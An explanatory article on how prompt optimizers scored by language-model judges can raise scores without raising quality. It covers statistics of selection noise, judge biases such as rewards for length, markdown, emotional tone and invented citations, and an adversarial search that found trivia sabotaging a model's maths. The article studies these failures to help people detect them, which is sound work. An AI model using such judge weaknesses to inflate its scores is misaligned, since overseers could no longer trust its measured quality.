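# Goodhart effects when prompts are optimized against language-model judges

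## How prompts are optimized against a judge's score

A prompt is an instruction, often with a few worked examples, that tells a language model what to do with an input. Results depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and people long searched for good wordings by trial and error. A prompt optimizer is software that automates this search. It proposes changes to a prompt, runs each version on a set of cases, scores the outputs and keeps the version that scores best. It does this without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It can also tune a pipeline, a program that calls language models in one or more steps, each with its own prompt.

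The score usually comes from an automatic metric or from a judge. An automatic metric is fixed code, such as a check that the output matches a known answer. A judge is a language model that marks an output or picks the better of two. Both make mistakes, and a search that maximizes the score rewards outputs that were given high marks by mistake as much as outputs that earned them. The score can therefore rise while the outputs stay the same or get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

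### One round of optimization

Suppose a maker of dishwashers wants to answer customers' questions from its manual. Its pipeline has two prompts. The first turns the question into a search of the manual, and the second turns the passages found into a reply. The second prompt starts as "Answer the customer's question from these passages." The company has 200 old questions. It holds out 100 from the optimizer, gives the optimizer 40 to learn from, and uses the other 60 to choose between prompts.

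The software draws three of the 40 questions and runs the pipeline on them. One customer asks why the machine stops halfway with a flashing light, and the pipeline replies that the filter is blocked and needs cleaning. The judge receives the question, the passages and the reply. It returns a score of 0.5 and a critique that the reply omits the manual's instruction to switch off the power first. The other two replies get 0.6 and 0.7, so the average is 0.6.

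The software then calls another language model, the optimizer model, which is often stronger than the model that answers customers. It sends the optimizer the current prompt, the three questions and replies, the scores and the critiques, and instructs it to write a better prompt. The optimizer returns the same prompt with a new sentence added: "State any safety step in the passages before you describe the repair." The pipeline answers the same three questions again under the new prompt, and the judge's average score rises to 0.8. Because the score rose, the software keeps the new prompt and scores it on the 60 selection questions before starting the next round. When the budget runs out, the company gets the prompt with the highest average on those 60 questions.

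Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, write the problem down in general form. For a pipeline Φ with prompts p, and cases x₁ to xₙ, the optimizer looks for the p that maximizes

(1/n) · Σ μ(Φₚ(xᵢ), xᵢ′)

where μ is the scorer and xᵢ′ is whatever the scorer needs to know about the case besides the output, such as a correct answer. A prompt can be any string, and the optimizer has no derivative to follow, so an exact solution is out of reach and every method samples. Quality enters the formula only through μ.

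The quantity in the formula is the proxy score. The company cares about target quality, which is whether customers get correct, complete and safe advice. Checking this requires an independent measure, meaning evidence that the optimizer never used, such as the verdicts of a service technician who reads the replies without seeing the judge's scores. Judge gaming is a rise in the judge's score that comes from the judge's errors rather than from better replies; the term doesn't imply intent. Overoptimization is the stage of a search at which the proxy score still rises while target quality falls. How soon a search reaches this stage depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the search selects for a higher score. Trying more candidates, for example, increases the pressure.

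DSPy is a software framework in which people write pipelines as programs and run optimizers on them. Its tutorial *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* uses a haiku writer as an example, which shows how far a proxy can be from its target. The metric gives 0 to a poem that contains the name of the season and 1 to any other text, so a program that returned empty text would score 100%. The untuned program scores 30%, which the guide attributes to the model not having been told this rule and to haiku not strictly following it anyway.

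Held-out cases guard against a different failure, in which a prompt fits the questions in the optimization set but does badly on new ones. This can happen even when the scorer is always right. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares several optimizers, one of which tuned a small model's prompt on competition mathematics problems from 2022 to 2024. The tuned prompt scored 20% on the 2025 problems, while the untuned prompt had scored 27%. All these problems have checkable answers. Held-out cases reveal this kind of loss, but they don't reveal judge gaming if the same judge scores them, because the judge makes the same errors on the new cases.

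### What flows back from the scorer

Optimizers differ in how much they learn from each evaluation. The least talkative channel is a bare number. OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, shows the optimizer model a list of the 20 best instructions so far, each with its score, from lowest to highest, together with three sample cases from the task. The optimizer model then writes eight new instructions, the software scores them, and the list gets updated; a default run has 200 such steps. Nobody tells the model why an instruction did well. It has to continue the pattern. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, a run that started from "Let's solve the problem" at 60.5% reached 78.2% at step 6 with "Let's do the math!" and 80.2% at step 107 with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem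 step-by-step." (The paper's "scorer LLM" is the model that does the arithmetic. It is not a judge in the sense used here; the scores are plain accuracy.)

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses written criticism as well as a score. Its method, ProTeGi, runs the current prompt on a batch of labelled cases and collects the errors. A language model reads these four at a time and describes what in the prompt might have caused them. Pryzant and colleagues call this criticism a "gradient", after the quantity in numerical training that indicates which way to change each weight. A second call edits the prompt to remove the fault, and a third paraphrases the result to produce more variants. The method carries four prompts from one step to the next (a beam search). To save money, it drops weak candidates after a few evaluations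 and uses the remaining evaluations on promising ones. The scorer supplies the failed cases and the scores for ranking prompts, but the criticism is the language model's guess at the cause.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison with numerical training, in which an algorithm computes the error at the output and passes it back layer by layer. TextGrad passes back written criticism instead. In the dishwasher pipeline, the judge's complaint about the missing safety step would apply first to the reply. One model call would then suggest how to change the answering prompt, and another how to change the search so that it finds the right passage. Each link in the pipeline adds one extra call per round. A last call rewrites each prompt using the criticism collected for it. The method mainly passes back the evaluator's text and doesn't need a numerical score,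 though in the paper's prompt experiments a new prompt replaced the old one only if it did better on a validation set. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradients a metaphor. A numerical gradient follows from the function by calculus, whereas a written critique is one model's opinion about what would help, and it may be wrong about the direction.

MIPROv2, DSPy's successor to the MIPRO method of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, uses numerical scores both to select worked examples and to guide its search for a prompt. It first runs the pipeline on training cases and keeps the runs that the metric accepts as candidate examples. A language model then writes candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program, those examples, and a random tip such as "be concise". Finally, a statistical model learns from past trials which combinations of instructions and examples tend to score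 well, and picks the next one to try. Each trial uses 35 cases by default, and MIPROv2 periodically tests the best combination so far on the whole validation set. Because only the whole pipeline gets a score, the statistical model has to infer which prompts contributed to it. The search chooses among the instructions already written and does not revise them. If a judge served as the metric, the examples in the final prompt would be outputs that the judge had approved.

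The fifth method, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), gives the optimizer model the most feedback. Its scorer returns a number and a text, which may be a compiler error, a list of the documents that a search missed, or a judge's critique. The optimizer also receives the execution trace, the record of what each step of the pipeline received and produced. It revises one prompt at a time, under standing instructions to pick out niche facts about the task from the feedback and write them into the new prompt. A revision that beats its parent on a small batch (three cases in the published experiments) enters a pool. GEPA uses a distinctive rule to choose which prompt in the pool to revise next. It records which prompts score highest on each selection case, discards any prompt that another one matches or beats on every case, and picks from the rest at random, favoring those that lead on more cases. A prompt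 that does well only on questions about error codes can therefore stay in the pool despite a poor average, and later prompts can inherit its wording.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B. Their pool improved on the untuned prompts by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best prompt and 5.1 for a beam search. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad raised it to 59.1 and MIPROv2 to 58.7. GEPA's developers ran these comparisons themselves, but they gave the methods roughly equal budgets. GEPA's budget on Qwen3 8B was between 1,839 and 7,051 pipeline runs per benchmark, which gives an idea of the optimization pressure in ordinary use.

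Most of this evidence comes from experiments that scored outputs against known answers. OPRO maximized accuracy on labelled sets, and ProTeGi maximized agreement with human labels. TextGrad's prompt experiments also compared outputs with known answers, using a language model for the comparison in one of the three tasks. The gains in these papers are therefore gains in correctness on the benchmarks. If a team uses the same search procedure with a judge's score instead, a higher score no longer guarantees more correct answers.

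### Kinds of judge and why teams use them

Teams use a judge because they often have no correct answers to compare outputs with. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) note in *PrefPO* that labelled data and elaborate scoring functions are impractical to produce for every field in which someone wants to use a language model. Even with labels, simple comparison works poorly for long outputs, since two good replies to the dishwasher question may share few words. DSPy's *Metrics* therefore recommends language-model feedback for most applications. Cost is another reason, because the company pays for the judge, usually a larger model than the one that does the work, only during optimization. The cheaper model then runs alone with the improved prompt.

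The simplest judge gives a single score to a single output. A rubric judge answers several questions about the output instead. In DSPy's example for a program that writes tweets, the judge answers whether the tweet contains the correct answer and whether it is engaging. Code then adds up the two verdicts, but gives zero if the answer is wrong or if an automatic check finds that the tweet is over 280 characters. The judge checks correctness against a reference answer supplied by the team, but has only its own reading of the tweet to judge engagement.

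DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* describes a ready-made judge that would suit the dishwasher company. One call estimates how much of a reference answer the reply covers (completeness, c), and another estimates how far the retrieved passages support the reply (groundedness, g). The score is their harmonic mean, 2gc/(g + c), which is low if either part is low. During optimization, the judge converts this score to pass or fail, with a default threshold of 0.66. A reply that covers the whole reference answer but has only half its content backed by the manual (c = 1, g = 0.5) scores 0.67 and passes. It therefore counts as much as a flawless reply during optimization, and improving it would not raise the prompt's score.

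PrefPO, the optimizer of Singhal and colleagues, relies entirely on a pairwise judge, which chooses between two sets of outputs. It draws two prompts from a pool, runs both, and gives the judge the outputs along with a description of what the user wants. The judge picks the better set and writes a critique, which the optimizer model uses to rewrite the losing prompt. The judge never sees the prompts, so a prompt that calls for careful work gets no credit unless its outputs are better. PrefPO can run with or without labels. Comparing outputs means the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, but it only shows which set is better, so a bad set can still win against a worse one.

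### Agreement on ordinary outputs and on selected ones

A team can check a judge against people before relying on it. Qualified readers and the judge mark the same sample of outputs, and the team counts how often they agree. The team needs to compare that rate with chance and with how often people agree with each other. A pairwise judge that guesses at random agrees with people half the time, and even a very good judge will fall short of 100% because people disagree among themselves.

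PrefPO offers indirect evidence that a recent judge can do well on ordinary material. With GPT-5 as both judge and optimizer, the version without labels came close to the version with labels on six of nine reasoning tasks, so on those six the judge's preferences evidently guided the search about as well as the correct answers did. These tasks have definite answers, though, which a strong judge can often work out for itself. For a question about what a particular dishwasher does when its light flashes, the judge has to rely on the passages it is given.

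Suppose the company's check goes well. Technicians read 1,000 replies from the starting prompt and find 700 right and 300 wrong. The judge passes all the right replies and 40 of the wrong ones, which cite a section number of the manual that the judge treats as evidence for the claim. The judge therefore gives the prompt a score of 74% and agrees with the technicians on 96% of replies. The optimizer then finds the instruction "Always cite the section of the manual." Every reply now cites a section number but is otherwise unchanged, so just as many customers get wrong advice as before. The judge passes all 1,000 replies, which raises the score from 74% to 100% and lowers agreement with the technicians from 96% to 70%.

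The 96% was a true figure. It was an average over the replies that the starting prompt happened to produce, and in that mixture the judge's weak spot came up 40 times in 1,000. An optimizer changes the mixture, and changes it in the direction of high scores, where undeserved passes lie alongside deserved ones. A larger sample of ordinary replies would pin down the 96% more precisely and would say no more about the replies to come. (A search over many candidates also favours lucky scores, a separate effect with its own statistics.)

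The chance that a search will find such a weak spot is harder to estimate, but language models do behave badly on some prompts that ordinary testing misses and a prompt optimizer can find. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, so that it looked for additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. It found trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On 30 problems that the search had not used, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the answer.

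A judge is also a language model, but that search aimed at failure and controlled the model's instructions directly. An optimizer working against a judge can influence it only through the replies it reads, and can also raise the score by making those replies better. Whether the optimizer improves the replies or exploits the judge depends on which is easier to find, and that depends partly on the feedback it gets from the scorer. OPRO would have to find the section-number instruction by chance among the eight new prompts it generates at each step. GEPA might find it in the first round, from a critique such as "the reply does not cite the manual".

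## Why picking the highest score overstates or lowers quality

The winning prompt's average score on the dishwasher company's 60 selection questions can be too high for two reasons. The first is luck, since the questions may happen to suit the prompt, or the judge, whose scores vary a little from run to run, may happen to score it high. The second is that the judge may make the same mistake every time, such as giving credit for section numbers. Luck inflates the winning score, but the winner is usually still better than the average candidate. A repeated mistake can lead the search to prompts that produce worse replies.

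### Selection on noise

Suppose an optimizer has N candidate prompts whose quality follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It can use only each prompt's score, which is the quality plus a standard normal error that is independent of the quality.

The variances of quality and error add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25 on average, so the highest of 50 scores averages 1.41 × 2.25, or about 3.18. Quality and error have equal variances, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.59. The winner is still better than a typical candidate on average, but its score overstates that lead by a factor of two. With a perfect scorer, the winner's expected quality would have been 2.25.

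If the error has standard deviation σ instead of 1, quality makes up 1/(1 + σ²) of the winner's score on average. Writing κ for the expected highest of N standard normal draws,

expected score = κ · √(1 + σ²)

expected quality = κ / √(1 + σ²)

| Candidates (N) | Error (σ) | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
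| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2 | 5.03 | 1.01 | 4.02 |

Adding candidates slowly raises both the score and the quality. The gap between them widens as noise increases, and the last row of the table has the highest winning score but the lowest quality.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a version of this for prompt optimizers, which compare several rewrites with the current prompt on the same n cases. The variance of the error is proportional to 1/n, so four times as many cases halve the typical error. The measured gain of the best of K rewrites exceeds its true gain on average by

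(1 − h²) · σ_w · κ_K + E[c]

Here σ_w is the spread of the measured gains within one batch of rewrites, excluding error common to the whole batch, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The last term is the average of that common error, c. With h² = ½, σ_w = √2, K = 50 and no common error, the formula gives 1.59 again. Common error arises because all the rewrites are compared with the same prompt. If that prompt scored too low on these cases by chance, every rewrite looks like an improvement. This distorts the reported gain but not which rewrite ranks first.

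Hu and Tang measured the overstatement on tasks scored by fixed rules, so there was no judge to game. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school arithmetic problems. When 16 cases were used to decide which rewrites to keep, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out cases by 13 to 20 points. With 256 cases, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

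The same happened with GEPA. With 16 validation cases, its validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but held-out accuracy rose by only 19.2. On Banking77 the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. When GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimized, the validation score rose by 25 points on both tasks and held-out accuracy by only 1.6 and 4.1. A larger validation set made the reported gains far more accurate, but it didn't lead GEPA to better prompts, because evaluating each candidate used more of the budget and GEPA could try fewer of them. MIPROv2 did find better prompts on TREC with a larger set. Its held-out gain was 5.8 points with 16 cases and 11.4 with 256.

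Noise alone can also lower quality if most candidates are worse than the prompt they would replace. In Hu and Tang's runs, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements. If a rewrite is really 5 points worse than the current prompt, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, the rewrite will score higher about 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain will be too high by 7.6 points on average. An optimizer that drew new cases each round and accepted every apparent gain could make the prompt steadily worse while logging only gains.

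In practice, optimizers reuse their cases, and later rewrites have to beat the current prompt's score even if that score was lucky. This may be why the slide didn't appear in Hu and Tang's main runs. On Banking77 with 16 cases, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate two questions that people often answer with the same number: how well the winning prompt did on the cases used to choose it, and how well a prompt would do on new cases, on average, if someone reran the whole search and deployed the result. The two questions have the same answer when there is no search.

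### A judge with a consistent bias

Now remove the luck and give the judge a bias. Let L be the amount of text that a prompt adds to each reply, and let the quality of the replies be

Q(L) = L − L²/4

The first additions supply missing steps, and later ones make the important steps harder to find. The judge assesses quality, Q(L), correctly but adds a point for each unit of length, L, so its score is Q(L) + L, or 2L − L²/4.

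Quality peaks at L = 2, where its slope, 1 − L/2, is zero. At that point quality is 1 and the score is 3. The score keeps rising until L = 4, where its slope, 2 − L/2, is zero. By then the score is 4, but quality is 0. An optimizer that starts at L = 0 and adds one unit at a time gets scores of 1.75, 3, 3.75 and 4, while quality goes from 0 to 0.75, 1, 0.75 and back to 0. Customers end up with longer replies that are no better than the ones they got at the start.

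Overoptimization begins at L = 2. Stopping there would have kept the whole gain, and stopping at L = 3 would have kept three quarters of it. The turning point isn't visible in the score, which rises smoothly through L = 2 and flattens only near L = 4. A rule such as "stop when another unit of length adds less than a point" would have worked here, but only someone who already knew the size of the bias could have picked that threshold.

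The larger the judge's bias, the more quality falls. If the judge adds k points per unit of length, the score peaks at L = 2 + 2k, where quality is 1 − k². A bias of 0.1 lowers quality to 1% below its maximum, and a bias of 0.5 lowers it to 25% below. If k is above 1, the optimized prompt is worse than the one the company started with.

An error that is the same for every candidate prompt does not change which one scores highest. A judge that scores Q(L) + 1 is wrong about every reply, but its score still peaks at L = 2. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes this point about best-of-N, which generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The error can also vary between questions. If the judge marks all replies about error codes too low by the same amount, every prompt loses equally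 on those questions. A constant error matters only when someone relies on the level of the score, for instance by releasing any prompt that averages above 0.8, or when generous marking gives good and excellent replies the same maximum score.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal.

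The first example shows regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, as when a prompt wins because the 60 selection questions suited it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in agent theory, describes this as the easiest kind to beat, with the advice "just use Bayes". Someone who knows how noisy the scores are can correct the winner's 3.18 to 1.59. This improves the estimate, but the same prompt still wins if all the scores are equally noisy.

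Extremal Goodhart occurs when a very high proxy value takes the system outside the range where people saw the proxy track the goal. In the length example, longer replies really are better up to L = 2, so a judge that gives credit for length will look sound to anyone who checks it on short replies. In other cases, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes abruptly beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and considers it harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

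Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes in the process that linked the proxy to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a scorer may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Section numbers could work the same way in the dishwasher pipeline. Suppose that when a reply cited a section number, the search had usually found the right passage. The instruction "Always cite the section of the manual" would then produce the number whether or not the search succeeded. Causal Goodhart fits prompt optimization well because a new instruction changes how the outputs come about, whereas best-of-N only selects among outputs the model already produces.

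Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals, such as a seller of spare parts who knows what the judge rewards and supplies the company with help pages full of it. Ordinary prompt optimization fits this category badly because the optimizer has no aim apart from raising the score. Manheim and Garrabrant's "cobra effect" is closer. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, in which a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. In this effect, a regulator rewards an agent for raising a measure, and the agent raises it in a way the regulator overlooked. An optimizer model instructed to raise a judge's score is in a similar position, though the effect doesn't depend on the model having goals. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because the models were too weak for such strategies, but they warned that more capable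 models might behave differently.

### How quality changes as selection gets stronger

In the first example quality keeps rising with more selection, and in the length example it rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) works out which patterns are possible for best-of-N and similar methods. Let q(u) be the average quality of outputs at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring output a model might produce to 1 for the highest. A single random output is equally likely to come from any rank. The rank of the highest-scoring of N outputs has probability density N·uᴺ⁻¹, which concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues derive four patterns from the slope of q at the two ends of the ranking.

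| Quality as N grows | Slope of q at the bottom | Slope of q at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") | positive | negative |
| Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") | negative | positive |
| Falls throughout | zero or negative | zero or negative |

The function q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰ is an example of the second pattern. Quality follows the ranking almost exactly up to rank 0.95 and then collapses. The expected quality of the best of N is N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100), which rises from 0.49 for a single output to a peak of 0.82 at N = 10, falls back to 0.49 at N = 100, and then declines toward zero. So even when a judge ranks 95% of outputs almost perfectly, picking its favorite from a thousand candidates gives a worse expected result than taking a single output. Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 responses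 from a small language model. They made the score equal to quality except among the highest-scoring few percent, where they reversed the relationship. As N increased, the quality of the best of N rose and then fell.

Khalaf and colleagues present the table's four patterns as the only possible ones, but this holds only if q changes direction at most once along the ranking. With q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, for instance, quality rises until N = 4, falls until N = 26 and rises again. The slope of q at the bottom of the ranking also doesn't determine whether quality first rises or falls, because a single random output can come from anywhere in the ranking. If q(u) = u/2 − u², the slope at the bottom is positive, yet the higher-scoring of two outputs is worse on average than one random output. The slope at the top, if it isn't zero, does determine whether quality eventually rises or falls.

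Whether selection raises quality at first depends largely on how common the overrated outputs are. Wahi calculates this for a model with five possible outputs. When the scorer overrates two outputs that together make up 4% of draws, average quality rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at N = 8, then falls toward 0.10. When another scorer overrates a worthless output that makes up half of all draws, quality falls from the start.

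Rare large errors matter more than their frequency suggests, because picking the highest score favors outputs that the judge has greatly overrated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, compare several distributions for an error that is independent of quality. With normal errors, as in the first example, quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter. With exponentially distributed errors and bounded quality, it levels off. If the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, stricter selection can lower quality. They suggest that in such cases even a correlation of 0.99 between score and quality might not justify keeping less than the top 14%, which is roughly the best of seven. This result applies only loosely to a judge that scores from 0 to 1, because its errors can't be unlimited in size.

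The independence of error and quality is a strong assumption, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. If quality and error are normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the share of a very high score that consists of quality is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the share is one half, as in the first example. It stays positive as long as quality varies more than the error does, which is the case Majka and El-Mhamdi consider. It turns negative if c is below −a, meaning that when an output gets worse, the error in its score tends to grow by more than its quality falls. Picking the highest score then lowers quality, even though every distribution is a bell curve.

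### What fresh cases can reveal

A prompt's average score on a set of cases has three parts:

score = quality + b + e

The term b is the judge's average error on this prompt's replies, taken over all the questions customers might ask. The term e is the random error from these particular questions and this run of the judge. An optimizer that maximizes the score selects for true quality, b and e together. When the company scores the winning prompt on its 100 held-out questions, it gets a new e, which had no part in the selection and is zero on average. The drop from the selection score to the held-out score therefore estimates how much of the selection score came from e. It gives no information about b, which is the same in both scores because the prompt and the judge haven't changed.

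If the error in the first example is all luck, the winner's average will fall from 3.18 to 1.59, its true quality, when it is scored on new questions. In the length example, the score on new questions is still 4 and the quality is still 0.

This check detects only errors that change with the cases, and some errors that behave like noise during selection do not change. For example, a judge might score one prompt's replies slightly too high because of phrasing unrelated to their quality. Many such small preferences, scattered across the candidates, would produce the same statistics as the first example, with a winner at 3.18 and a true quality of 1.59. But the judge would apply the same preferences to new questions, so the held-out score would stay at 3.18.

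Adding more cases has the same limitation. It shrinks e but not b, so an optimizer working against the length-biased judge would reach L = 4 more reliably with 256 questions than with 16. Suppose the company's winning prompt averages 0.80 on the selection questions and 0.74 on the held-out ones, and technicians using the same scale would give those held-out replies 0.55. The company can find the first 0.06 of the excess by comparing the two averages, but it can find the other 0.19 only by having the technicians read the replies.

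## What language-model judges reward by mistake

The 0.19 that only the technicians could find comes from errors the judge repeats on every batch of replies, such as giving extra credit for length or bullet points. An instruction can trigger most of these errors directly. For example, "Use bullet points" changes how a reply looks whether or not its advice is right. Researchers have measured many of these preferences. Some have almost disappeared since 2024, others are as strong as they were, and the effect of length has reversed in some models.

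### How experimenters isolate a preference

To measure a preference, an experimenter takes a pair of replies, changes one feature that shouldn't matter, and asks the judge again. Some verdicts would change by chance even without the edit. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original pair twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on repetition

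A judge that changes 26 of 100 verdicts after the edit and 10 of 100 on repetition has an excess of 16.

Whether a test reveals a judge's bias can depend on which reply is edited. If a judge marks padded replies down, padding the worse reply has no visible effect, because that reply was losing anyway, and the judge looks unbiased. The bias appears only when the experimenter pads the better reply. Lukassen and colleagues tried several edits on both the better and the worse reply. They compared two older judges with five 2026 models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), and told all of them to ignore the order and length of the replies. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts.

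| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the replies | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse reply | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better reply | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Give either reply an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse reply | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better reply | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
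| Claim that most people prefer the worse reply | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |

### Length

The best-known case of length bias is AlpacaEval, a benchmark that gave a language model 805 instructions and compared its answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, a judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo estimated the probability that the model's answer was better, and the average of these probabilities was the model's win rate.

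Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how much one line in the prompt could change a model's AlpacaEval win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers is 50% by definition. Telling it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information lowered the rate to 22.9%, and telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. The instruction to give more detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that an earlier version of GPT-4 scored with its standard prompt.

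Their remedy was to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(m + φ · tanh(d) + g)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. Here m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and g adjusts for how hard each instruction is. The length difference d is in standard deviations, and φ measures how strongly it affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so further increases in length have less effect on the verdict. After the fit, setting d to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

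For example, suppose a model with m = 0.1 and φ = 0.66 answers an instruction of average difficulty (g = 0), and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.66 × 0.76, or 0.50, so the predicted chance of a win is logistic(0.1 + 0.50), or about 65%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.1), or about 52%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the verbose one. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

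A detailed answer may win because it contains more of what the reader needed, but the regression removes credit for that detail along with credit for padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models at equal length. The regression can also give a model too much credit. If a model's short answers lose because they are bad, the regression may attribute the losses to length, so the fit includes a mild penalty on the length coefficient φ to limit this.

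Longer answers are sometimes better, so a judge that prefers them may be right. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses two sets of answer pairs to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for content. In 50 pairs, a language model had expanded the shorter answer, typically from about 64 words to 178, without adding new facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was a full answer cut at a sentence boundary, from about 485 words to 182, which removed real content. A judge that responds only to length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds to content would choose it only in the second, where the shorter answer is missing something.

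All five judges chose the complete answer over the shortened one in 88 to 100% of pairs, but three of them also favored answers lengthened with filler. Soumik measures the preference for filler as the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could be due to chance.

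A much larger test seems to contradict this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdicts of 21 judges, some of them models from early 2026. Every correlation was below 0.011, including those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. But the pairs came from a standard benchmark, where answers differ in many ways besides length. A judge that rewarded filler in some pairs and preferred a short, correct answer in others could show a correlation near zero. The judge's instructions also differed between the two studies, and Norman and colleagues used only one set. A near-zero correlation on ordinary answers doesn't show how a judge will respond when a prompt lengthens every reply.

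The five 2026 judges in the table changed their verdicts when the better reply was padded, but hardly at all when the worse one was. They penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. The penalty is partly justified, since filler makes a reply worse to read. But a team can't assume whether its judge rewards or penalizes length, and a judge that penalizes it could lead an optimizer to cut a safety step.

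### Formatting

Soumik tested formatting with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer used markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and the other gave the same content as plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for one position couldn't account for the result. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was close to neutral, at 0.10.

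Headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, so some preference for them is reasonable. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose between versions of 30 answers with and without markdown. They picked markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give. GPT-4o picked markdown for 53% of the same answers, but the other four judges picked it for 73 to 97%, a much stronger preference than the two people showed.

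Two readers and 30 pairs are weak evidence, and the effect varied with the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown for every mathematics answer, but in creative writing their scores were 0.25 and 0. Markdown may really help with technical material, which would explain part of the gap. The tests ran between April and June 2025. Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so it is unclear whether the newer judges have the same preference.

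### Tone, citations and expected vocabulary

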